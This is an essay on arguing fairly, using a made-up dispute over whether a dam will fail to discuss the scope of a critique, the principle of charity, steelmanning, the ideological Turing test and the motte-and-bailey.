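4. So a critic may judge the essay's argument without reading the book.

The first premise is false for some texts. If Ruth wrote only to announce her book, or told a story to explain an idea, she never offered the complete argument a critic might look for. The second is false for texts with a specialised audience. A critic answering the ninth post in a series can expect its readers to know the first eight. The third holds only once the critic understands the essay. If Ruth defines "fail" in her book and refers readers there, Daniel has to look up the definition, but he still doesn't have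 to evaluate her measurements.

Ruth could reply with an argument of her own:

1. To say that an author has no good case is to judge all the reasons she has published and not withdrawn.
2. A critic cannot assume that one text contains them all.
3. He cannot judge reasons he has not seen.
4. So a critic who says that Ruth has no good case must first read her body of work.

The second premise is false if an author declares that one text contains her complete case, and critics may then take her at her word. The more serious objection is a practical one: if critics had to read everything, an author could protect herself from criticism by publishing faster than anyone could read. But the argument requires a critic to read only what bears on the question, and he can use an index, ask the author where to look, or make a smaller claim. The third premise does not hold if the unread reasons depend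 on one he has refuted, though he would need evidence of that dependence, perhaps from a summary that Ruth endorses.

With these qualifications, both arguments can be sound. The first allows us to judge the essay, and the second limits what we can conclude about Ruth's case as a whole. They seem to conflict because Daniel wrote that "the case against the dam" had collapsed, which could mean either the essay's argument or Ruth's whole case. Ruth uses the second argument to dispute the claim about her whole case, while Daniel uses the first to defend the claim about the essay, and neither has answered the other.

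### Chains and separate routes

A successful critique of one text should lower confidence in the author's conclusion by an amount that depends on how the refuted step connects to the rest of their case. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose Ruth's case requires three premises: the leak is growing (probability 0.9), a growing leak will wash out the core of the dam (0.8), and nobody will repair it in time (0.7). If the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. If Daniel then shows that the gauge was unreliable, and the probability of the first premise falls to 0.3, the chance that all three are true falls to 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168. He has removed two-thirds of the support for her conclusion without discussing the other premises.

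Now suppose instead that Ruth has two separate arguments, the comparison and the seepage. Each would be enough by itself, each has a 0.6 chance of being right, and they are independent. The chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which leaves 0.84 for the conclusion. When Daniel disposes of the comparison, the seepage still gives 0.6. A reader who had accepted both arguments should now be less worried, but should still think that the dam will probably fail. A reader who had seen only the newspaper also started at 0.6 and now has no reason from Ruth at all. (These sums leave out the chance that the dam fails for some reason Ruth never mentioned.)

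Separate arguments often share a premise. Suppose both of Ruth's arguments depend on nobody repairing the dam, which has a probability of 0.75, and each also depends on a separate premise with a probability of 0.8. Each argument alone gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Together they give 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72, which is lower than the 0.84 they would give if they were independent, because repairing the dam would defeat both. If Daniel refutes only the comparison, the other argument still gives 0.6. If he finds a signed repair contract and the probability of the shared premise drops to 0.25, the two arguments together give only 0.24.

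A critic who wants his objection to a short essay to apply to the author's whole case should look for a premise that her longer writings also need. If she replies that her case survives, she should explain how it holds without the premise he refuted.

### Who has to find the stronger argument

Walton and Macagno require the critic to produce the text he claims to attack. Their test does not cover an author who agrees that she made the argument but says she has a better one elsewhere. The simplest rule there is that each side must support what it asserts.

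Daniel has no duty to search Ruth's book if he concludes only that her essay's argument fails. To conclude that she has no good case, he has to look in the obvious places. These include the book, which is about the same dam and is named in the author note under her essay, but not a paragraph in a 1998 newsletter.

When Ruth replies that her real argument is elsewhere, she is claiming that a better argument exists, so she should locate it. She wrote the book and can find the page in a minute, while Daniel might need a week. To reply adequately, she should say where the argument is, state it briefly and explain why the criticism does not apply to it. She might write, "In chapter 4 I show that the leak has been growing for thirty years, and that is a problem whatever the dam stands on." Then even readers who never open chapter 4 will know what the disagreement is about.

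"Read the rest" is too vague, because Daniel could read all of it and still not know which argument Ruth meant. If he came back unconvinced, she could always say he had missed the important part, and no amount of reading would prove her wrong. But it is a fair answer to a critic who claims to have refuted everything and admits to having read 900 words. He has claimed more than he can support, and Ruth can point that out without citing chapter 4, though doing so gives nobody a reason to think the dam will fail.

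Once Ruth has named the chapter, Daniel has to read it or narrow his conclusion. If he has no time to read it, he can make his verdict conditional, as Walton recommends for cases with too little evidence, and say that her case has failed if chapter 4 also relies on the comparison. If he reads it and finds a mistake, Ruth may tell him that the real argument is in chapter 7, and then that it is in an unpublished lecture. At some point he can reasonably ask her which argument she would most like to defend, and answer that one.

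When an author is dead or doesn't reply, Walton asks judges to keep strictly to the text and to give the author the benefit of the doubt between competing readings. Anyone defending the author then has to cite the chapter they are relying on.

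## How to summarise a thinker fairly

Walton's advice to give an absent author the benefit of the doubt is one version of the principle of charity, the rule that readers should give an unclear passage the most reasonable of its plausible readings. People mostly cite the rule to accuse others of breaking it. They often expect too much of it, since a critic can follow it and still describe an author wrongly.

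### Where the principle comes from

Argumentation scholars borrowed the principle of charity from the philosophy of language, where Donald Davidson was its most influential advocate. Lewiński explains the problem Davidson wanted to solve in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012). An English speaker is trying to learn German from a man called Kurt, without a dictionary or translator, and hears him say "Es regnet". She doesn't know what the words mean or what Kurt believes, and she can't work out either without the other. Davidson's solution is to assume that Kurt is usually right about things like the weather around him. If he agrees to "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, the words probably mean that it is raining. Kurt can still be wrong sometimes, and she can revise her guesses as she learns more. But she can identify his mistakes only by first taking him to be right about most things, because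 people can only disagree intelligibly "against a background of massive agreement".

Daniel showed Ruth this sort of charity as soon as he took her word "dam" to mean a dam. Disputes about fair criticism begin later, when a critic understands the sentences and has to decide how to state the argument.

### Scriven's rule and the objections to it

Michael Scriven gave the classic version of the rule in 1976, when he said that critics should look for the best possible interpretation of a text rather than the worst. Even if a writer has said something strictly untrue, Scriven thought a critic might reword the passage slightly to mean what a sensible person would more likely have meant. His reasons were partly fairness and partly practical, because an author who has only been careless can fix the wording and carry on. Suppose Ruth had written that the two dams were identical when one was two metres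 taller. Daniel could refute her by measuring them, but she would only have to change "identical" to "nearly identical".

The logician Ralph Johnson thought that slight rewordings would lead to larger ones. He asked why a critic should overlook bad reasoning merely because it was obviously bad, and summed up his view as "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!" A critic who keeps repairing the text ends up constructing most of the argument himself, with only the outline coming from the author. Trudy Govier similarly held that a critic should put close attention to what the author wrote, including her irony and qualifications, ahead of any presumption that she was being reasonable. Walton and his co-author Chris Reed worried particularly about unstated premises, because a generous critic may supply one that the author never accepted and so create a kind of straw man.

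None of these critics wanted to abolish charity. Govier kept a moderate form of it, in which we presume that people think their own claims are sensible and their own arguments sound, but we need not agree with them. She would choose the reading that gives the most plausible argument only when the evidence supports several readings equally well. Ruth's essay states that the dam will fail. If nothing else in it suggests that she meant "might", the evidence favours the literal reading, and Daniel should report that she wrote "will".

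Even when two readings are tied, it can be hard to tell which is more charitable, because the one that makes the argument stronger may make its premise harder to defend. Lewiński's example is "Don't trust him, he's a liar." If "liar" means someone who has lied at least once, the premise is easy to defend, but the argument is hopeless because it would rule out trusting anybody. If it means a habitual liar, the argument is much better, but the speaker has a lot more to prove.

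### Charity to one side at the expense of the other

Lewiński's main complaint is that writers on charity usually picture one author and one interpreter, whereas an argument has two sides. In his example, a student says that his weekend wasn't bad because "some of us" got tickets to a sold-out concert. If only one of them did, his claim is true by a logician's definition of "some", which is at least one, but false in ordinary conversation, where it means three or more. A friend takes it the ordinary way and objects. Anyone judging between them has to pick a meaning. If the judge picks "at least one", the student's premise is true and the friend is guilty of a straw man, but if the judge picks "three or more", the premise is false and the friend is right to object.

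Lewiński sets out the resulting paradox in six steps, which come to this:

1. A judge is obliged to be charitable to an arguer.
2. In a competitive argument, charity to the person defending a claim is typically uncharitable to the person attacking it.
3. Charity to the attacker is, in the same way, typically uncharitable to the defender.
4. So the judge cannot meet all these obligations.
5. The judge is required to meet all of them.
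6. Nobody is required to do what is impossible.

Each step looks acceptable by itself, but steps 5 and 6 cannot both hold given step 4. Lewiński's solution is to weaken step 1. The judge should first look for evidence that settles the meaning, and then for a reading that both parties accept or that is fair to both. Charity applies only if these fail, and the setting then determines who receives it. In a criminal trial, the accused gets the benefit of the doubt and the prosecutor does not. A journal referee should be equally hard on vague claims in a manuscript. In a classroom, the student making the claim gets the benefit of the doubt, and a teacher who attacks every loose phrase is teaching badly.

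Lewiński adds in a footnote that an interpreter can be strict with whoever has the burden of proof. Although a newspaper is neither a courtroom nor a classroom, this rule works quite well for Ruth and Daniel, because it stops both from claiming afterwards that they meant something more modest. Ruth has the burden when she claims that the dam will fail, so a judge should not read "fail" as "leak a bit" to save her essay. Daniel has it when he claims that the case against the dam has collapsed, so the judge should not read "the case" as "one comparison" to save his reply.

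Lewiński excuses the arguers themselves from any duty of charity. He compares them to chess players, who reasonably attack the weakest point on the board, and says that a critic may start with whatever is easiest to refute. This makes sense if the whole argument depends on the weak point, but Ruth's seepage measurements do not depend on her comparison. Unlike a chess player, Daniel is also the only source many of his readers will have for what his opponent said, because they will never see Ruth's essay. He can criticise the argument as harshly as he likes, but his summary of it has to be one that a neutral reporter could have written.

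Daniel can often answer both readings instead of choosing between them. If Ruth's word "fail" is ambiguous, he can explain why the comparison doesn't show that the dam will collapse, and add that if she means it will leak, every old dam does. Lewiński warns that this can produce too many alternative versions of a debate, but for one disputed word Daniel needs only an extra sentence.

### Repairing an argument and saying whose it is

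Accuracy, charity and steelmanning are different, and steelmanning means making an opponent's argument stronger than the opponent made it. Suppose Ruth writes in an essay, "The same builders put up the dam in the next valley, and look what happened to it." Daniel is accurate if he reports that she compares the dams. He is charitable if he takes "builders" to mean the firm rather than the individual labourers, since the sentence allows both readings and only the first gives her a sensible point. If he adds that the firm may have used the same bad cement in both dams, he is steelmanning, because Ruth never mentioned cement.

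Someone who wants to know whether the dam is safe should think about the cement, but the argument about cement is Daniel's, not Ruth's. If he refutes it, he has not refuted Ruth, and if it is a good argument, that doesn't make her essay any better.

Aikin and Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, call an improper strengthening of someone's argument an iron man. In their main example, Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, in a television interview how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with the tax rises under Ronald Reagan. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70 to 28 per cent under Reagan, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The blogger's claim is much easier to defend than Cantor's, but it does not explain the tax rises Stahl had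 asked about. By crediting Cantor with the better claim, the blogger made Stahl's accurate criticism seem to miss the point.

Strengthening someone's argument is sometimes courteous. For example, a student says that John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it, seems impossible because they wouldn't know what they wanted. The professor restates this as a worry about whether people can be separated from their social relations. The student probably didn't mean that, but he learns how to make a better objection. Aikin and Casey think strengthening is improper when the improved argument is still unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, when the repair takes time needed for more pressing matters, when it encourages someone to keep making bad arguments, or when it makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.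 Their later paper, *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), treats the difference between proper and improper strengthening as a guide to the limits of open-mindedness.

The risk of making earlier critics look unfair matters most when an author has written several texts. Suppose a friend of Ruth's tells the newspaper that her essay was obviously about the growing leak, and that Daniel ignored it. The leak may be an excellent argument, but Ruth made it in her book, not in the essay. The friend can't credit the essay with it without wrongly accusing Daniel of misreading the essay.

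### Rapoport's rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised a set of rules for critics that he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The critic starts by restating the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way" (quoted in Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025, *The Ideological Turing Test*). Then, before criticising, the critic lists the points on which the two agree, especially any that are not widely accepted, and mentions anything learned from the target.

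Dennett expected this to make the target more willing to listen. Younis found in her experiments that accurate restatement did not win over onlookers, but she did not test its effect on the author. Writing the list of agreements also shows the critic which premises are in dispute. Daniel agrees with Ruth that the same firm built both dams and that the other one failed. He disagrees only about whether that failure is relevant.

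The author's gratitude is an imperfect test of a summary's accuracy. Ruth might refuse to approve any summary that was followed by a refutation. She might also, as Stevens warned, accept a weakened version of an argument whose details she has forgotten, or be delighted with a summary that makes her sound wiser than she was. Daniel would learn more by sending her his summary and asking which sentences are false.

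### The ideological Turing test

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a check that does not depend on the author's approval. His ideological Turing test adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A critic tries to state a view well enough that the people who hold it take him for one of them. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Ideological Turing test*, Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals could give a coherent account of the conservative view because people like him actually listened to conservatives. The test would let someone check whether liberals can give such an account.

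A person can describe a view well enough to pass as a believer without having any sympathy for it. In 1978 Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, joined the Ku Klux Klan by telephone and had a white colleague attend in person. By the end of the investigation, the local chapter wanted to put him in charge. Stallworth had to know what Klan members thought, but he did not have to improve their arguments or give them the benefit of the doubt.

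Rob Bensinger, who has worked on communications at MIRI, thinks the standard for ordinary arguments should be describing an opponent's views accurately. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), he says that people use the word "charity" for finding out what somebody really thinks, for improving on it, and for being friendly, and that they switch between these meanings without noticing. What a person believes is a question of fact, but Bensinger thinks charity tempts people to treat it like a game in which everyone deserves a fair share of the points. He would keep friendliness as a separate aim and guard against the bias towards thinking badly of opponents. For him, passing the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) means getting the substance of an opponent's beliefs and reasoning right, and doesn't require imitating their jargon.

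He also notices that people can use the word "uncharitable" to dodge criticism. If an objection makes their conclusion sound absurd, they can call it uncharitable without saying what the better reading would be.

Bensinger quotes two people whose critics had often tried to improve their arguments. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that "steel-man" versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views. Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning is for when you have heard a bad popular account of quantum mechanics and want to know what a competent physicist would say. In a conversation with someone you respect, he thinks you should try to describe their view as they would, and offer a steelman only to explain your own assumptions. He adds that steelmen usually turn out weaker than the original. An author who takes this position can complain that a critic misreported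 his argument or ignored a better one he had published, but he can hardly complain that the critic failed to improve it.

Zack Davis disagreed in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He usually wants to know about the world rather than about other people's opinions of it. He could not pass for a believer in extrasensory perception, and he is content not to take the time to learn. He also does not want people to have to pass such a test before they criticise him, since that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. If someone makes a flawed objection to his ideas, he would rather fix the flaw and see whether the repaired objection succeeds, as programmers routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own. He would ask someone to restate his view mainly when they kept misrepresenting it.

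A commenter on Davis's post suggested that steelmanning is best for positions and the ideological Turing test for people. This seems about right, and which one a critic should use depends on the scope of the conclusion. If Daniel wants to tell the town whether its dam is safe, he should consider the best argument he can find or invent, whoever made it, but to say that Ruth is wrong, he has to report what she argued. Davis says that to refute an opponent's arguments knowably, you must be able to show that you know what they are.

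### How well people restate opposing views

Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, paid Americans on both sides of the debate over Barack Obama's health care law to describe the most common arguments for and against it. He then used language-processing algorithms to compare their imitations of the other side's arguments with genuine ones. Partisans had a limited ability to reproduce the other side's arguments or to tell genuine arguments from imitations. Politically sophisticated participants gave better accounts of their own side but not of the other. The imitations were generally less extreme than the originals, so critics who misjudge their opponents may sometimes portray them as too moderate.

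For *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* (2024), Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols asked 902 Democrats and Republicans in 2019 to write at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a party, and assigned half of them the party they opposed. They promised a bonus to writers who convinced most of their readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned up to four dollars for spotting the fakes. The readers did no better than chance, even when the statements claimed to come from their own party. Strong partisans did about as well as moderates at both writing fakes and detecting them.

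The two studies' findings agree more than their titles suggest, because in both, people struggled to tell real partisans from imitators. Yeomans treats this as a failure of understanding, while Mastroianni and his colleagues treat it as a success for the imitators. Both interpretations have some merit. A statistical model classified about 70% of Mastroianni's statements correctly, so the fakes did differ from the real ones in ways that readers missed. Readers also tended to believe whatever they read, which made the imitators' job easier.

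Brand and colleagues studied three British disputes, over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They asked 600 people to give three reasons for their own side and three that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with these reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation of the other side passed if that side rated it at least as highly as its own reasons on average. By this standard, about 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, about 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

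The researchers also used an absolute standard, under which raters had to "agree" or "strongly agree". Vegans imitating non-vegans passed only 32% of the time, against 71% for non-vegans imitating vegans. This gap doesn't show that vegans misunderstand people who eat meat, because non-vegans gave even their own side's reasons an average of only 4.49 out of 7, so an accurate imitation could fail. When the pass mark was lowered to 4 ("neither agree nor disagree") to correct for this, the two groups did equally well.

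Reading about the topic and discussing it with opponents did not make people better at imitating them. Those who passed did think somewhat better of the other side. Under the absolute standard, 70% of people who passed on veganism rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative standard, the figures were 58% and 56%. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, assigned 203 people to defend their own or the opposing side, in a debate or in writing, to see whether this could reduce hostility. However, people can come to like their opponents without describing them any better.

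Before anyone rated the British imitations, the researchers rewrote them in the first person and removed the sneers, which no editor does for critics in print. One writer had called vaccine refusers idiots who thought they would become magnetic, but the raters saw only a sincere fear of becoming magnetic.

These results are mildly encouraging about large groups whose slogans everyone has heard. They are weaker evidence about a critic summarising one author, whose argument may include a chain of premises, an unusual definition and a figure she revised last year. A person can write a hundred passable words as a Democrat without reading a book by one. A commenter on Mastroianni's study objected that a real Turing test would let the judges ask questions, and this would be a much better way to test whether a critic understands a single author. If Daniel understands Ruth's case, he should be able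 to predict how she would answer an objection she has not yet heard, such as a cheap way to seal the leak.

### A procedure for critics

A critic who wants to summarise an author fairly can work through six steps.

1. Fix the scope. Write down the sentence you hope to be able to defend at the end. "Ruth's essay gives no good reason to expect the dam to fail" needs much less reading than "Ruth has no good reason to expect it".
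2. Find the author's own fullest statement. Authors often say which of their works this is. For a narrow verdict it is enough to check that the author isn't using a word in a special sense, but a verdict on her whole case has to deal with its arguments.
3. Date each claim. This catches changes of mind, and it also keeps the numbers straight. "Within fifty years" means by 2066 in a book from 2016 and by 2071 in an essay from 2021.
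4. Separate what the author said, what her words imply and what you have inferred. Use different verbs for them. Ruth *says* that the dam will fail within fifty years and *is committed to* its failing within a hundred, but Daniel can only *suspect* that she wants the valley evacuated.
5. Say what you did not read, if readers would otherwise assume that you had.
6. Limit the verdict to match. Check the headline too, since somebody else may have written it.

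It helps to do the fourth step with the text open. People remember the gist of what they read and forget the wording, so a critic who summarises from memory may mistake his own inference for something the author said.

### Three summaries of Ruth

Suppose Ruth's book came out in 2016. In chapter 4 she presents thirty years of seepage measurements, and in chapter 9 she concludes that the dam will probably fail within fifty years unless the council seals its core. In the 2021 newspaper essay she writes that the dam will fail within fifty years, and her only argument is the comparison with the next valley. When a radio presenter asks her about Daniel's reply in 2024, she says that the council has since improved the drains, that she would now put the figure nearer eighty years, and that the comparison was never her main reason.

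Here is an unfair summary:

> Ruth has been telling people since 2016 that the dam will collapse within fifty years because a similar dam in the next valley did. In 2024 she admitted that she had got the date wrong, and she abandoned the comparison.

Almost every phrase in the summary has some basis in Ruth's writing, so its errors are hard to spot. But it attributes the essay's reason to the book, where she gave a different one. It also omits "probably" and the condition about sealing the core, both of which she included in 2016. She said she revised her estimate because the drains had changed, and new drains in 2024 do not show that the old estimate was a mistake. She also never abandoned the comparison. She said it was not her main reason, but people often keep secondary reasons.

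An over-generous summary might go like this:

> Ruth has long warned that an ageing dam with a growing leak is a risk to the town unless the council maintains it. She used the dam in the next valley as a vivid example for newspaper readers, and she has refined her estimate as conditions have changed.

The problem with this summary is that hardly anyone, including Daniel, could disagree with it. In 2021 Ruth said that the dam would fail, not just that it was a risk. The comparison was the only reason she gave her readers, so calling it an illustration makes Daniel's correct objection look like a misunderstanding. The summary is therefore an iron man. The phrase about refining her estimate also hides the fact that she changed it by thirty years.

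A fair summary is longer and less elegant:

> In her 2016 book, Ruth argues from thirty years of seepage measurements that the dam will probably fail within fifty years unless the council seals its core. In a 2021 newspaper essay, she said without qualification that it would fail within fifty years, and the only reason she gave was that a dam of the same design had failed in the next valley. In a 2024 interview, she extended her estimate to about eighty years because of improvements to the drains. She said the comparison with the other dam had never been her main reason, but did not withdraw it. I have read chapters 4 and 9 of the book but have not checked the measurements.

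Daniel can then limit his verdict to the essay. The comparison does not hold because the other dam stood on gypsum, so the essay gives no reason to expect this dam to fail. The argument in the book does not use the comparison, and he has not shown that argument to be wrong. If he has only a paragraph, he could leave out most of the history and write that he is answering the 2021 essay and has not assessed the separate argument from seepage in Ruth's book.

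Ruth would probably like the over-generous summary best. It might earn Daniel the thanks that Dennett describes, and her admirers might take him for one of them. The fair summary could irritate her, because it sets what she told engineers beside what she told the newspaper. A critic should therefore also show the summary to somebody who has never read the author, then hand them the texts. Someone who had read only the unfair summary would be surprised to find the measurements in the book, and someone who had read only the over-generous one would be surprised to read in the newspaper that the dam will fail within fifty years.

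### What the author owes in reply

Once Daniel has published a fair summary, an author who objects to it should be as specific as he was. If Ruth thinks he has left out her real argument, she should cite the passage where she makes it. If she thinks he has misread the essay, she should quote the words he got wrong and say what they mean.

She should also say whether she still holds the claim he criticised. "It was never my main reason" doesn't answer this. Someone who hears it on the radio cannot tell whether Ruth thinks the failure in the next valley is weak evidence about this dam or no evidence at all. She could settle the matter in a few sentences:

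> Daniel is right about the gypsum, and I withdraw the comparison with the next valley. I should not have written that the dam "will" fail. My argument is the one in chapter 4, which does not depend on the comparison, and I still think failure is likely without repairs.

If the newspaper keeps the essay on its website, Ruth should ask for a correction there, since people who read the essay may never hear the interview. If she instead thinks that Daniel is wrong and that the design was at fault whatever the ground was made of, she should defend the comparison rather than direct him to the book. She can do both, as long as she says which argument she is defending at each point.

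If she does withdraw the comparison, Daniel should not treat the withdrawal as a confession that the dam is safe.

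## What a motte-and-bailey is and what only looks like one

When Ruth pointed to her book, Daniel said that she was retreating. Authors retreat under criticism for good reasons as well as bad ones, so a retreat alone doesn't show that she used a motte-and-bailey.

### The castle and the doctrine

The manoeuvre is named after a type of castle. People wanted to live in the bailey, which had a ditch around it. They could easily fight off a few raiders struggling across the ditch, but it was useless against a larger force. Everyone then moved into the tower on the motte until the attackers gave up and the owner took back his land.

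Shackel argued in 2005 that some doctrines survive in the same way. One of his examples is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that "truth is already power" and that the political question is "truth itself". This sounds like a startling claim that the facts depend on who is in charge. But within a page or two Foucault also defines "truth" as a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaced the word with that definition throughout the passage, he was left with some rather ordinary remarks about social institutions.

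The bailey here is that power makes things true, and the motte is that power affects which statements a society produces. Shackel attacks the bailey with a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that any adequate theory of truth must imply that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that a belief is true exactly when a society's procedures have produced it.
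2. Two thousand years ago, such procedures had produced the belief that the sun revolves around the earth.
3. So that belief was true at the time.
4. The belief that the sun revolves around the earth is true only if the sun revolves around the earth.
5. So two thousand years ago, the sun revolved around the earth.

A defender of Foucault can escape the argument by rejecting step 1 and saying that Foucault was only describing institutions. Shackel replied to this defence in 2014. He thought Foucault meant readers to take him as offering a radical theory of truth, since otherwise his choice of the word "truth" makes no sense. Foucault's admirers can retreat to his definition when a philosopher challenges them, then go back to talking about truth afterwards.

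That year Shackel also corrected people who called the motte-and-bailey a fallacy or a kind of equivocation, which means using a word in two senses as if it had one. A fallacy is a faulty argument, but a doctrine is a body of propositions, which may be false but can't be a faulty argument. A doctrine can also have many adherents, who need not all defend the same part of it. Some of these doctrines do depend on an ambiguous sentence. "Morality is socially constructed" sounds like cultural relativism, but may mean only that people get their beliefs about right and wrong from their society. Others don't need ambiguity. Ruth could move between "the leak is growing" and "the dam will fail" whenever it suited her, even though the two sentences plainly mean different things.

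### "Motte, therefore bailey"

Anyone who holds such a doctrine will be tempted to offer arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey just as well. Shackel calls the crudest form of this fallacy "Motte, therefore Bailey". Ruth would commit it if she proved that the leak was growing and concluded from this that the dam would fail.

Some invented figures show how much is missing. Take a hundred dams like Ruth's, of which fifty have growing leaks and ten will fail. Suppose that dams of this kind never fail without a growing leak, so that all ten are among the fifty. The bailey then entails the motte. Before anybody inspects Ruth's dam, the probability that it will fail is 0.1 and the probability that it has a growing leak is 0.5. Once she proves the leak, her dam is one of fifty, of which ten will fail. In general, if the bailey B entails the motte M:

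P(B given M) = P(B) / P(M) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

The leak doubles the probability of failure, so Ruth is entitled to call it evidence. But the dam will still probably stand. She needs a further reason to think it is one of the ten leaking dams that will fail rather than one of the forty that won't.

If an author falls back on a motte because nobody could deny it, it supports the bailey even less. Daniel said that every old dam leaks. If 95 of the hundred do, then proving that this one leaks raises the probability of failure only from 0.1 to about 0.105.

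Critics can make the opposite mistake and conclude that the motte is false because the bailey is. Under the original figures, if Daniel proves that the dam will not fail, it is then one of ninety dams, forty of which have growing leaks. The probability of a growing leak has only dropped from 0.5 to about 0.44, so the council may still have a leak to mend.

The formula requires the entailment. If two of the ten doomed dams were going to be overtopped by floods without ever leaking, only eight of the fifty leaking dams would fail, and proof that Ruth's dam leaks would make its probability of failing 0.16.

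### Why each side can accuse the other

The Slate Star Codex post that compares weak-manning with the motte-and-bailey takes examples of both from religion. In the motte-and-bailey example, some believers hold that God parts seas and makes people out of ribs. When an atheist objects, they say God is just another name for the beauty and order of the universe, and when he leaves, they return to their original claim. In the weak-man example, an atheist refutes a believer who wants all gay people killed when he should be answering the Pope.

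Describing these moves as swaps between strong and weak positions can be confusing, because the bolder claim is the weaker position. Jamal (2023), in a philosophy forum post titled *The motte-and-bailey fallacy*, avoids this problem by distinguishing the moves by who changes the claim. In a motte-and-bailey, the author retreats from a bold claim to a safe one, while in a straw man, the critic interprets the author's safe claim as a bold one.

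When Ruth and Daniel each say that the other has moved the claim, putting their statements in date order will often show who did. If Ruth had only ever written that the leak was growing, Daniel moved it. If she wrote that the dam would fail and now says she was only talking about a leak, she moved it. But both may be at fault. Ruth might back away from "will fail" in the same week that Daniel uses a weak man by presenting her newspaper essay as her whole case, and neither fault would excuse the other.

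Alexander also finds the pattern among people who expect AI to transform the world. Some of them say that a "singularity" is certain, defining it as a time when technology is so different that nobody can imagine it. Hardly anyone would deny that technology will probably get very strange. But the rest of the time they use the word for an intelligence explosion, a specific scenario in which AI systems rapidly make themselves more intelligent. An intelligence explosion is much less certain, and agreeing that the future will be strange does little to establish that one will happen.

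### Two tests of the charge

The philosopher Richard Chappell proposed two tests after critics made the charge against him. He defends effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the time and money people give to it. His claim is that efficiently promoting the good of everyone, impartially, is worth having as one project in life among others. A couple of people on Twitter accused him, or the movement, of using this near-truism to hide a far more extreme view. Chappell suggested asking two questions:

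- Would the proponent be satisfied if you joined them in the motte?
- Does the proponent need the bailey to support what the view commits them to?

In his own case, he answers yes to the question about satisfaction, because he would be satisfied if more people accepted the moderate claim and acted on it. He answers no to the question about need, because someone can choose an effective charity over a less effective one without giving up caring for their own children. He thinks his critics took a view he had long advocated, called it a motte, and invented a bailey to go with it.

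People who predict a singularity would probably do worse. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion is unlikely to be satisfied if everyone agrees only that technology will get strange, and that agreement wouldn't support plans that depend on the explosion.

Ruth's case is harder. Suppose she says the dam will fail and asks the council to spend £2 million on sealing its core. Daniel accepts only that the leak is growing. Ruth is not satisfied, because she wants the core sealed, so the question about satisfaction seems to count against her.

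But she may not need the claim that the dam *will* fail. Suppose that a failure would cost the town £100 million and that sealing the core, which costs £2 million, would certainly prevent it. At a probability of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 × £100 million = £20 million, and sealing the core is worthwhile at any probability above 0.02. Ruth's request therefore depends on the claim that failure is a serious possibility, which lies between the two claims she and Daniel are arguing about. If she wanted to move the whole town at a cost of £60 million, the same calculation would require a probability above 0.6, and the leak alone doesn't show that the probability is that high. Daniel should first find out what she is asking for, because that determines whether she needs the bailey.

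A writer can also sincerely want readers to accept both claims. Chappell says he likes utilitarianism (roughly, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being) and is happy to defend it when that is the topic. Presumably he would be pleased if his critics became utilitarians. But he doesn't offer the moderate claim as a proof of utilitarianism, and his advice about charities doesn't depend on the theory.

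Ruth could be in the same position. She may be convinced that the dam will fail and separately want the leak repaired because the town is losing water. If Daniel agrees to the repair, she will thank him and keep trying to persuade him that the dam will fail. Under a strict reading of the question about satisfaction, this counts as a motte-and-bailey, because she wants him to accept more than he has. But she has only tried to convince him of two things. She would be cheating if she told the newspaper that Daniel now agreed the dam would fail, when he had agreed only about the leak.

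The tests can also be too lenient. They usually rely on authors to say whether they are satisfied, and Chappell was judging his own case. Ruth might be content with the repair and have no use for the larger claim, but still tell newspaper readers that the dam will fail, because the editor prints letters that say so. I would use Chappell's questions to find out which claim an author cares about, but a critic has to look at what she did with the two claims to judge whether she misused them.

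### Harris's objection

The motte-and-bailey charge drew criticism before it was widely known. Randy Harris, a professor of rhetoric, replied to a conference paper in which Shackel had presented some of these ideas two years before the 2005 article. *Commentary on Shackel* (Harris, 2003) describes Shackel as "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight" as the postmodernists he accused of hiding in their mottes. Harris extended the castle metaphor by having the critic repeatedly retreat to a siege engine. He wanted critics to examine such disagreements with more care and respect. Jamal quotes the passage and connects it with the principle of charity, saying that a critic may place an author in the bailey because the author is easier to defeat there.

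Shackel's published article gives Harris some support. Shackel presents his labels as additions to "a vocabulary of dismissal" and explains that he is tired of repeatedly refuting the same manoeuvres. He calls postmodernism as a whole a motte-and-bailey doctrine, but says there is no time to defend so large a claim in detail. A tired critic with a ready label is likely to apply it to some people who don't deserve it.

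He may also be wrong about which claim his opponent wants to make. Shackel found Foucault's modest claim mundane, but a historian who studies how courts and hospitals decide what to record might find it the more interesting one and care little about theories of truth.

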